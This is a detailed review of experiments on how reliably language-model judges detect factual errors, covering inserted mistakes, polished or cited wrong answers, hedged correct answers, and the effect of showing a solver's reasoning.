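On a set made up of copies and misconceptions, the overall judgement was already 93–97% accurate, and listing the answer's claims raised that to 96–98%. So for a strong judge with a reference, splitting the answer into claims adds little when the error is a blatant misconception. On one set with incomplete answers, listing the answer's claims lowered accuracy by 7–16 points, because a list of what an answer contains doesn't show what it leaves out. Listing the reference's claims and checking the answer for each one worked best on that set, with 87–98% accuracy for the three judges tested this way.

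### Do the 2024 miss rates still hold?

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested much newer judges on long research reports written by AI agents. They told a language model to rewrite one passage of each report to introduce a fault, keep the passage fluent and change nothing else. Two annotators checked every pair of original and altered reports. Each judge scored the two reports separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher. The best of 14 judges, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 47.5% of 200 pairs. The success rate was 38% for GPT-5.4, 35% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

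Many of those faults weren't factual. Wang and colleagues class 83 as failures of faithfulness, but only 29 of these are false or invented statements, and the rest are bad citations or missing evidence. On the 83 pairs, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 52% of the time and the other three judges 30–37%. Some of these successes could be luck, because a judge that detected none of the faults, but whose scores varied slightly between runs, would score the original higher in up to half of the pairs.

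With a rubric, grading passage by passage instead of scoring the whole report raised GPT-5.4's detection rate from 38% to 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 57%. Presumably a fault that barely affects the impression of a whole report stands out more in a single passage. Rubrics also helped when the judges scored whole reports, raising Gemini's rate from 12.5% to 32.5%, whereas in 2024 they had increased GPT-4-Turbo's misses in single-answer grading. The difference may again come from the scale. Wang and colleagues averaged the ratings on several criteria, so losing one point on any criterion lowered the final score.

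Newer judges did better on shorter texts. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three judges lowered their scores for chatbot answers after a language model had introduced a fault or added a requirement that the answer didn't meet. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 63–65% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 65–69%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B 47–53%. The ranges reflect which of two models had written the changes, so the miss rate for errors depends partly on which model inserts them. The faults include factual errors, broken formatting and missing content, but the paper doesn't give a separate total for factual errors.

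The same judges did worse when they had to pass or fail elementary maths solutions. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 41–55% of the errors and Gemma only 9–10%, even though their verdicts on the unaltered solutions matched the answer key about 96% and 91% of the time, respectively.

None of these studies gave the 2024 answers to a newer judge, so they can't show a trend directly. Judges still seem to miss a single fault in a long report more than half the time when they score the report as a whole. Current judges probably miss fewer than half of the faults in short chat answers, since they missed about a third of a mixed set. They miss far fewer than half of blatant misconceptions when they have a reference to compare against.

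### Small errors and large ones

Judges mostly missed changed numbers, such as dates, more often than negated statements, which are usually larger errors. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4-Turbo missed 59% of changed numbers and 46% of negated statements when grading single answers. The figures were 85% and 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 89% and 81% for Claude 3 Opus. With its best pairwise prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed 40% of changed numbers and 27% of negated statements, but with two other pairwise prompts it missed negated statements slightly more often. GPT-4o also did better on negations in *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific falsehoods. It located the false passage 66% of the time when it was a negation, and 47% of the time when it was a swapped name or term.

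A negated statement may be easier to catch because it clashes with the sentences around it, not because it matters more. The results on the reasoning problems lend some support to this. In some of those problems, GPT-4-Turbo had changed only the final result and left the correct working in place. Although this is a serious error and the working contradicts it, GPT-4-Turbo as a single-answer judge missed 44% of these changes, compared with 23% of errors in the calculations.

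Deleted facts were the hardest to detect. GPT-4-Turbo missed 64% of them with the plain prompt and 99% with the rubric. Nothing in such an answer is false, so the judge has to identify what is missing.

The levels in the EURECOM experiment differ in how many facts are false, so the experiment doesn't show how much the seriousness of an error matters. In the answer to "Who breaks a tie in the US Senate?", the first two corrupted versions change the number of the constitutional article and the count of past tie-breaking votes, but still correctly name the Vice President. A cleaner test would put one error in each answer and vary only how serious it is. Wu and Aji compared minor errors with major ones in 2023, but they also varied the length and the quality of the English.

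## Experiments that pit polished wrong answers against plain correct ones

A judge can catch an error and still choose the answer that contains it because that answer is longer or better written. Experiments that keep style constant can't show this, so other researchers give the judge a well-presented wrong answer alongside a correct one that is shorter, clumsier or more hesitant.

### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

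In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) took 40 general questions from a public set for testing chatbots. They left out mathematics, coding and creative writing, so that ordinary readers could grade the answers. GPT-4 then wrote twelve kinds of answer to each question. Six of them were about 100 words long:

- a correct answer
- an answer with one minor factual error
- an answer with about three minor errors
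- an answer with about three major errors
- a correct answer with the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English
- a correct answer with the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner

The other six repeated this list at about 50 words. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those that lacked the intended faults.

One question was about the most effective ways to deal with stress. The answer with minor errors suggested ten hours of sleep and meditation guided by "John Zen". The one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The intermediate learner's answer gave sound advice but in ungrammatical English, beginning "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly".

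Each kind of answer was compared with every other kind on all 40 questions, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude-1 each judged all of them, as did 377 crowd workers collectively. Another 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries (the "experts") judged a sample of 200. The prompt asked the two models to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, then name the better answer or declare a tie.

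Wu and Aji turned these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every player, here a kind of answer, starts with the same rating, in this case 1000. The gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other, with a win counting as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. After each comparison, a player's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected scores, so an upset moves the ratings more than a predictable win. Because the order of the comparisons affects the result, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

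| Kind of answer | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 | 1091 |
| Correct, spelling mistakes | 1213 | 1126 | 1138 | 1041 |
| Correct, half the length | 1096 | 1052 | 1029 | 970 |
| Correct, bad grammar | 771 | 904 | 1108 | 1015 |
| One minor error | 1415 | 1265 | 1137 | 1074 |
| Several minor errors | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 | 1032 |
| Several major errors | 861 | 979 | 892 | 1025 |

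GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, which implies that the long answers would win about 65% of the time. It rated answers with several major errors 90 points above correct but ungrammatical ones, which implies a win rate of about 63%. Claude-1 put both pairs in the same wrong order. The experts rated the first pair about equal and put the ungrammatical correct answers far above the ones with major errors. The percentages are predictions from ratings that combine each kind of answer's results against all eleven others, so the actual results for either pair may differ.

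GPT-4 detected many of the errors. Its ratings of the fluent 100-word answers fell steadily as the errors got worse, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings implies that the correct answer would beat the worst one 97% of the time. But GPT-4 penalized errors too lightly compared with other faults. Relative to the full-length correct answer, its ratings dropped 276 points for several minor errors and 386 for halving the length. They dropped 621 points for several major errors and 711 for bad grammar. The experts' ratings dropped 270 points for major errors and only 54 for bad grammar.

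Wu and Aji also read the reasons GPT-4 gave and found that it sometimes preferred an answer with several major errors to a short correct one even though it had noticed errors. The ratings imply that the wrong answer would win this pairing about 21% of the time. In some of those cases GPT-4 missed the errors, but more knowledge won't help a judge that has already noticed them. The instructions probably contributed too, because they asked for detail as well as accuracy, and a 50-word answer contains less detail.

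### Asking about accuracy alone

To correct this, Wu and Aji replaced the single question with separate prompts asking GPT-4 to compare the answers for accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated Elo ratings for each. On accuracy, GPT-4 rated short correct answers at 1158, ungrammatical correct ones at 1018, answers with several minor errors at 993 and answers with several major errors at 794. Both mistaken rankings disappeared. At these ratings, short correct answers would beat those with several minor errors about 72% of the time, and ungrammatical correct answers would beat those with several major errors about 78% of the time.

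The writing still affected GPT-4's accuracy ratings. It rated answers with one minor error, at 1120, above correct answers with bad grammar. A judge that considered only accuracy should have rated all six kinds of correct answer about equally, but their ratings ranged from 1200 down to 908, with short answers in bad grammar rated lowest. Some of that spread may be fair, because bad grammar can make an answer's claims unclear.

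When the judge had to give all three verdicts in response to a single prompt instead of separate ones, the accuracy rating of ungrammatical correct answers fell to 911, below the 1054 of answers with several minor errors. Wu and Aji suspect that the criteria influence one another when a judge considers them together, even if it is instructed to treat them independently. Separate questions didn't help the crowd workers, who rated short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major errors at 955.

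A single overall score has to weigh accuracy against an answer's other qualities. If the prompt doesn't specify the weights, they depend on the judge, and few users would choose the ones GPT-4 applied. With separate ratings, a developer can decide how much a wrong date should matter, or reject any answer that contains a false claim, however helpful it is. The results fit those of Doddapaneni and colleagues, whose pairwise judges also caught slightly more errors when the prompt named a factual criterion. Separate ratings can't help with errors the judge doesn't detect.

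The experiment used only 40 easy questions, some of its major errors were absurd, and both of its judges were retired long ago. Newer judges may not share their preference for longer answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had a model pad answers with extra words. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but all five of the 2026 language models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized it.

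### Citations, confidence and formatting

In Wu and Aji's experiment, brevity and bad grammar made correct answers less attractive, but the wrong answers had no special polish. In October 2026, Yin and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to strengthen each wrong answer with one of three cues and make the correct answer plainer, without changing what either one claimed. There were 500 pairs for each cue.

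For two of the cues, invented citations and confident wording, the questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions. One wrong answer in the confident set read, "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." The third cue was professional formatting, applied to wrong solutions of elementary maths problems. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The wrong solution gives him 90 pears and 290 fruits in total, with typeset equations, a heading for each step and a box around the result. The correct solution gives a total of 490 in plain text. Yin and colleagues checked 50 pairs per cue by hand and found that the rewriting read naturally and did not change the factual content.

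The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer. In the "warned" rows, the prompt described the cue and told the judge not to be swayed by it. In the "after review" rows, the judge examined its own verdict for bias and then decided again.

| Judge | Prompt | Confident wording | Professional formatting | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% |
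| | Warned | 99.0% | 96.8% | 90.6% |
| | After review | 99.4% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Standard | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| | Warned | 96.0% | 94.6% | 82.8% |
| | After review | 96.2% | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Standard | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% |
| | Warned | 96.4% | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| | After review | 96.2% | 95.6% | 65.6% |

With the standard prompt, confident wording and formatting rarely led a judge to the wrong answer, but citations often did. The prompt asked only about factual correctness, so trading accuracy for detail, as GPT-4 did in 2023, can't explain the effect of citations.

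A likely reason is that citations look like evidence. A reference to a 2021 paper suggests that somebody has studied the question, and the judges couldn't look the paper up. Calling a claim indisputable gives a judge no new reason to believe it, and elementary arithmetic is easy to check however it looks on the page. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a similar effect in comparisons of answers to research questions. When judges couldn't open the sources, citing a more diverse set of them raised an answer's win rate by about 5–8 percentage points. Human graders had the same preference, but a weaker one.

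### The missing baseline

Yin and colleagues report no verdicts on the same pairs before the rewriting, in the main results or the appendix, so the effect of the citations can't be separated from a lack of knowledge. Gemma may have scored 51% because it had almost no relevant knowledge and guessed. The citations could also have lowered its accuracy by 39 points from, say, 90%.

The confident set offers a rough substitute, since its questions came from the same collection. Gemma chose correctly on 92.8% of that set and Claude on 99.0%. If the two sets of questions were equally hard and confident wording didn't help the judges, lack of knowledge explains at most about 7 points of Gemma's 49% error rate on citations and about 1 point of Claude's 21%. Under those assumptions, the citations caused most of both judges' errors.

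Both assumptions may be wrong. Describing an answer as beyond dispute may make a judge less likely to accept it, in which case the confident set makes judges look more reliable than they are. The cues also overlap. The correct answer to one of the citation questions ended "not totally sure though", so that pair tested the effect of hesitancy as well as that of a citation. The correct answer that Yin and colleagues print as their example of hedged wording contains no hedge and simply states that nothing in particular happens to your hair and fingernails after you die. If many pairs are like that one, the test of confidence was milder than its description suggests.

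### When a citation counts against an answer

Two studies that did include a baseline show that citations don't always help a wrong answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added statements of authority to wrong answers and tested models that reason at length before giving a verdict. The statements swayed these judges on factual questions. On pairs labeled by human preference, the judges' accuracy stayed fairly stable, and in one set it rose by 8%. The paper suggests this is because the statement prompts the judge to check the claim again.

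Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations (books, web addresses and quotations) to answers from preference datasets, sometimes to the better answer and sometimes to the worse one. They mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. The typical decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time when no invented citation was attached. Its accuracy rose to 81% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 41% when the better answer had it, so these models evidently avoided answers with citations. The 2026 language models also changed verdicts when an invented citation was attached to the better answer.

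The results may differ from those of Yin and colleagues because the questions differed. A reference to a paper looks natural in an answer about phone batteries. Lukassen and colleagues' material ranged from code to role play, where a reference can look out of place, and they concede that some of their citations were implausible. They also counted an answer as "better" if a dataset labeled it as preferred, which doesn't mean it was true. The judges differed too, so the cause is unclear.

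Their design exposes a weakness in that of Yin and colleagues, who always put the citation on the wrong answer. A judge that always chose the answer without a citation would have scored 100% without being able to detect errors.

### Warnings

That weakness affects how to interpret the gains from warning the judge. The warning described the tendency to favor answers that cite academic sources, and explained that unverifiable references don't make an answer more correct and that an answer that sounds unsure can still be right. It raised accuracy on citations by 12 points for Claude and gpt-oss-120b and by 24 for Gemma. It corrected 62 of Claude's 106 wrong choices and, judging from the totals, changed about three right choices to wrong ones.

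Some of that gain is probably real. The warning gave the judges no facts about phones or vaccines, so a judge that improved may have started to use knowledge it already had. But it may instead have started to mark down any answer with a citation, which would produce the same improvement in this test. Testing pairs in which the correct answer has the citation would distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because many citations in ordinary use are genuine, and a judge that discounts them all ignores useful evidence.

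Warnings may work differently when a judge grades one answer at a time. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of judge and prompt on classifying answers as accurate or not. All the combinations were between 93% and 98% accurate, but longer and more detailed prompts almost always made the judges stricter, and a measure of leniency fell from 81% to 52%. A long warning could therefore reduce false acceptances just by making the judge reject more answers, including correct ones. Strictness can't explain the gains in Yin and colleagues' pairwise test, because the judge had to pick one of the two answers.

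The judges had less room to improve on the other two cues. With confident wording, the warning raised the accuracy of the two weaker judges by about 4 points and left Claude's at 99.0%. With formatting, it slightly lowered the accuracy of all three.

### Self-review

In the review, the judge received its own verdict, wrote an analysis of whether the named bias had influenced it, then saw that analysis and chose again. The review worked better than a warning at countering the effect of formatting, and about as well at countering confident wording. It worked less well than a warning at countering citations for Claude and Gemma, and there it corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 wrong choices.

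The Wakefield case was typical of the failures. The reviewing model recognized the falsehood but declared the verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question. The model had to decide whether the verdict showed bias, report bias only on "clear, specific evidence", and treat ambiguous cases as unbiased. These instructions encourage that outcome, because a verdict without written reasons contains no such evidence. In the second step, the judge then received the finding that its verdict was unbiased. Having the reviewing model check whether the chosen answer was true would avoid the question of motive, but Yin and colleagues didn't test this.

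They did rule out another explanation, that the model was defending its own work. Claude's accuracy after review was 83.4% when the prompt attributed the verdict to a different model and 83.8% when the prompt attributed it to Claude. They also tried asking about "any systematic bias" without naming one, but accuracy on citations reached only 80.8%, two points above the standard prompt. A general request to reconsider would therefore help little against citations when a developer doesn't know which kind of polish to expect.

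A judge's written reasons might not show a reviewer what influenced its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers with invented labels, then swapped the labels. On questions asking for factual explanations, swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, in favor of whichever answer had the newer date. A newer date can be a sensible reason to trust an explanation, but none of GPT-4o's written reasons mentioned the dates. The judges also favored answers labeled as an expert's over answers labeled as a human's, and almost never mentioned those labels in their reasons.

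### Correct answers that sound unsure

A plain correct answer may also lose because it admits doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured this effect with the baseline missing from Yin and colleagues' work. GPT-4o added hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" to existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. In one test, judges were given a reference answer and graded single answers to factual questions. In the other, they chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. The first two columns of figures below cover answers written by GPT-4.

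| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Correct answers accepted, hedged | Correct choice, both answers plain | Correct choice, only the correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |

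Putting a hedge in front of the same facts made every judge less accurate in the pairwise test, and Llama 3 8B fell below chance. In single-answer grading, hedges also lowered the rate at which GPT-4o accepted wrong answers, from 17.9% to 11.4%. In signal detection terms, its decision criterion became stricter by about half a standard deviation. But its d′, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, also fell from about 2.4 to 1.8.

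GPT-4o accepted slightly fewer wrong answers when they contained emphatic phrases such as "very confidently". When the correct answer was hedged, GPT-4o chose it 88.3% of the time over a plain wrong answer and 90.3% of the time over an emphatic one, and the other four judges showed the same pattern. Plain statements did better than either hedged or emphatic ones. These results support the suspicion that the emphatic phrases in Yin and colleagues' confident set helped the judges reject the wrong answers.

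The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a ranking. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

A judge that can't check answers has some reason to distrust hedged ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models were wrong 64% of the time when they hedged without being told to, and 40% of the time when they didn't hedge. But hedging is a weak sign of error, since three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and a judge with the reference answer doesn't need it. Some hedges in the 2024 test also went further than expressing doubt. One began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could read as declining to answer.

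People who graded the same material were about equally accurate whether or not the answers contained hedges, at 87.0% on hedged answers and 87.3% on plain ones. They had reference answers and were asked to judge correctness. Hedges do seem to put people off when they simply choose the answer they prefer, according to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which examined the human choices used to train reward models. A reward model in that study gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

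### Whether newer judges still penalize hedging

Recent strong judges seem to penalize hedging much less when the task is clearly to pick the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in only 1% of Yin and colleagues' pairs, which match a confident wrong answer with a supposedly hedged correct one. Gpt-oss-120b and Gemma chose wrongly in 7–8%, though some of those errors may come from lack of knowledge.

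The wording of the test answers also matters. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) began with a pilot of 80 answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mixture of Hindi and English. GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. Some of the hedged Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so the researchers replaced the templates and wrote 5,120 short answers. The judge, which had a reference answer, then accepted 99.8% of correct assertive answers and 99.9% of correct hedged ones.

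Reward models still penalize correct answers that express uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a current leaderboard, by opening the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer stated without hedging fell by 9 to 31 points, and by 22.6 on average. Training a language model on such scores would teach it not to express uncertainty.

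Outside questions of fact, model judges vary in whether they score confident or cautious wording higher. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that seven models scored hedged answers in mock job interviews below confident ones with equivalent content. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that GPT-4V, an older model that accepts images, gave higher ratings to cautiously worded answers.

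### Polish as a tie-breaker

Datta and Baitalik also had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of answers, again with a reference answer. When both answers were correct and differed only in tone, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and declared a tie in the other four. When the hedged answer was correct and the assertive one wrong, it chose the wrong one in only 2 of 1,280 cases. Its strong preference for an assertive tone therefore almost never led it to choose a wrong answer when it had a reference to check against.

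Formatting follows a similar pattern. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed five judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, lists and other markup. Four of them preferred the formatted version in 73–97% of pairs, while two human graders preferred it in 57% on average. Yet in Yin and colleagues' test, professional formatting on a wrong solution misled judges in fewer than one in ten pairs.

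If polish mainly breaks ties, it should change verdicts most often when a judge is unsure. The decision models make it possible to check this because they report a probability with each verdict. Across most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, adding a cue reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A polished wrong answer is therefore most dangerous on questions that the judge can barely answer, where the judge is also least likely to notice the error. The exceptions were an emotional tone and an invented citation on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts.

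## Experiments that attach fluent reasoning to wrong answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can show that reasoning to the judge or hide it. Sound reasoning should make a judge more likely to accept an answer, but fluent reasoning for a wrong answer may have the same effect.

To measure this, researchers have the judge grade the same answer to the same question once on its own and once with the reasoning attached. The answer's correctness doesn't change, so a consistent change in verdicts must come from the added text.

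### Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer

Earlier work by Ye and colleagues (2024) examined the reverse problem, a judge's tendency to ignore faulty steps because the final result is right. They called this "fallacy oversight." Their example gives two arguments that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. One relies on the fact that 0.8 is greater than 0.11, and the other on the false rule that a number with fewer digits is larger. A judge that looks only at the conclusion would rate the two equally.

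CALM, a framework that automatically edits answers and checks how judges' verdicts change, was used to test for this. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each of 500 maths and science questions, then rewrote the better one so that its logic made no sense. The six judges correctly switched their preference to the other answer between 91.7% and 98.5% of the time. But the test was easy, because the rewriting was meant to make the logic completely chaotic, and a subtle slip in an otherwise tidy argument is much harder to notice.

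A judge that overlooks a fallacy gives the reasoning too little weight. In the newer experiments, judges often give it too much.

### What judges do with the writer's reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges grade answers with and without the reasoning of the model that wrote them. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. In the main experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers. The judges had no reference answer. They had to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection may mean only that the judge had doubts.

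On Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches, 23.2% of the answers were correct. The paper reports "overconfidence", the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted. Dividing overconfidence by the 76.8% of answers that were wrong gives the false acceptance rates below. The false rejection rates are calculated similarly.

| Judge | False acceptance, answer only | False acceptance, with reasoning | False rejection, answer only | False rejection, with reasoning |
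|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 16% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 80% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 61% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

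All seven weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. The three stronger ones accepted fewer, although GPT-4o hardly changed. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence, and point out that the accuracy of Claude's verdicts rose from 76% to 84%.

But most of that gain came from stricter judging. Claude also rejected 44% of correct answers instead of 9%, which lowered its accuracy only slightly because more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%, and DeepSeek's would have risen only from 73% to 76%. Discriminability (d′), the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, didn't rise for any of the three models. Claude's fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, and DeepSeek's from 1.5 to 1.4, though with only 116 correct answers in the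 set, those falls could be due to chance.

By contrast, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge on GSM8K, a set of elementary maths problems, rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning. Accuracy rose because 94% of the answers were correct and the model began to accept almost everything, including 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12. Tu and colleagues also built a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers to harder maths problems. On that set, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's false acceptance rate from 34% to 87%, while GPT-4o accepted six wrong answers instead of one.

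Results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, were similar to those on Natural Questions. Qwen3-8B's false acceptance rate rose from 46% to 73%. DeepSeek's fell from 16% to 7%, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 38% to 68%.

Two of the printed examples suggest how reasoning attached to a wrong answer can lead a judge either to accept the answer or to doubt it. One question asks who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. The answer names Amanda Kessel instead of Lisa Stelly, and the reasoning puts the song on the wrong album before explaining that Kessel was a fan who took part in the shoot. The story is consistent, so a judge that doesn't know the facts has little reason to doubt it. The other question asks when Toyota first came to the United States. The reasoning gives 1958 but mentions that some sources might say 1957, which is the correct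 answer. A judge that reads this reasoning closely has a specific reason to doubt the answer.

Flawed reasoning still doesn't reliably show that an answer is wrong. Tu and colleagues note that developers usually train reasoning models only on whether the final answer is right, so a model can reach a correct answer through poor reasoning. That may be why the stricter judges rejected so many correct answers.

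### When a stronger model writes the reasoning

The stronger judges no longer appeared resistant when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning. In this set, the model answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly.

| Judge | False acceptance, answer only | False acceptance, with reasoning | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% | 76% | 51% |
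| GPT-4o | 17% | 87% | 88% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% | 80% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% | 90% | 56% |

A change in leniency can't explain these results. Claude accepted far more wrong answers, but it also rejected more correct ones, 22% instead of 8%. Its d′, a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 2.6 to 0.4, and GPT-4o's fell from 2.5 to 0.7. Both judges could tell most of these right and wrong answers apart before they read the arguments for them. In terms of the solver model, their verdicts were no longer independent of the answer they were grading.

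Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test that explanation. GPT-4o's results with reasoning from other models are roughly consistent with it. Reasoning from Qwen3-8B left GPT-4o's false acceptance rate almost unchanged, while reasoning from the 14B and 32B versions raised it by 7 and 6 points, and reasoning from DeepSeek raised it by 70. The models also gave different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the reasoning. Reasoning from weaker models may also contain more expressions of doubt, as in the Toyota example, which would make the judge less likely to accept their answers.

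### Breaking the flow of the argument

To find out what judges respond to, Tu and colleagues inserted a short passage of true general knowledge, unrelated to any of the questions, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The passage included facts such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days and that adults typically have 206 bones. The table gives the share of all answers that each judge accepted, on a set where 44.8% were correct.

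| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 91% | 61% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 87% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 85% | 75% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 49% | 18% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 24% | 1% | 2% |

When the facts came at the start, five of the six judges became much stricter, while Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. The passage cancelled all the advantage the reasoning had given Qwen3-8B's answers. It had less effect when placed at the end, perhaps because the judge had already read a coherent argument. Tu and colleagues compare the stronger effect at the start to a human reader distrusting an argument that goes wrong early.

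The judges became stricter but not clearly more accurate. DeepSeek accepted 1% of the answers when nearly half were correct, so it must have rejected almost every correct one. The paper gives only overall acceptance rates for this test, so it is unknown whether the other judges got better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Making the inserted statements false, for example by saying that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days, usually lowered acceptance further. Adding more false statements did not consistently lower it. GPT-4o accepted 13% of answers with one false statement and 8% with three, but 23% in the version with the most.

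Each of the true insertions, which Tu and colleagues describe as a test of fluency, is itself a fluent sentence. The insertions disrupt the connection between the reasoning and the question, so the result could equally mean that judges reward relevance.

### Explanations for answers about images

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026) helps to separate relevance from fluency. In its benchmark, JUPE, a judge grades an answer to a question about an image. The judge gets no reference answer, but it can see the image, so it could in principle check the answer. It rates the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the lower two ratings count as rejections.

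GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. It also wrote the explanations, each 80–100 words long. A plain explanation gives reasons for the answer. A step-by-step explanation is the reasoning the model produced along with its answer. For the persuasive versions, the model rewrote that reasoning using 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts.

The researchers added two controls. The empty explanation is a fixed paragraph about "carefully examining the image" that contains nothing specific to the question. The mismatched explanation is step-by-step reasoning taken from a different question in the same field, so an answer about national income might be paired with an argument about a country's disease burden.

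The table gives averages over 14 judges. The last two columns show the change in the decision criterion and in d′, compared with no explanation. A negative change in the criterion means the judges were more lenient.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in criterion | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
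| Step-by-step | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

A plain explanation misled the judges about as much as deliberate persuasion. Three models rated how much rhetoric each persuasive technique added, and the ratings did not correlate with how much the technique reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers. Threats, which scored highest for rhetoric, reduced rejection by 15.2 points, and dense information, which scored lowest, reduced it by 14.4.

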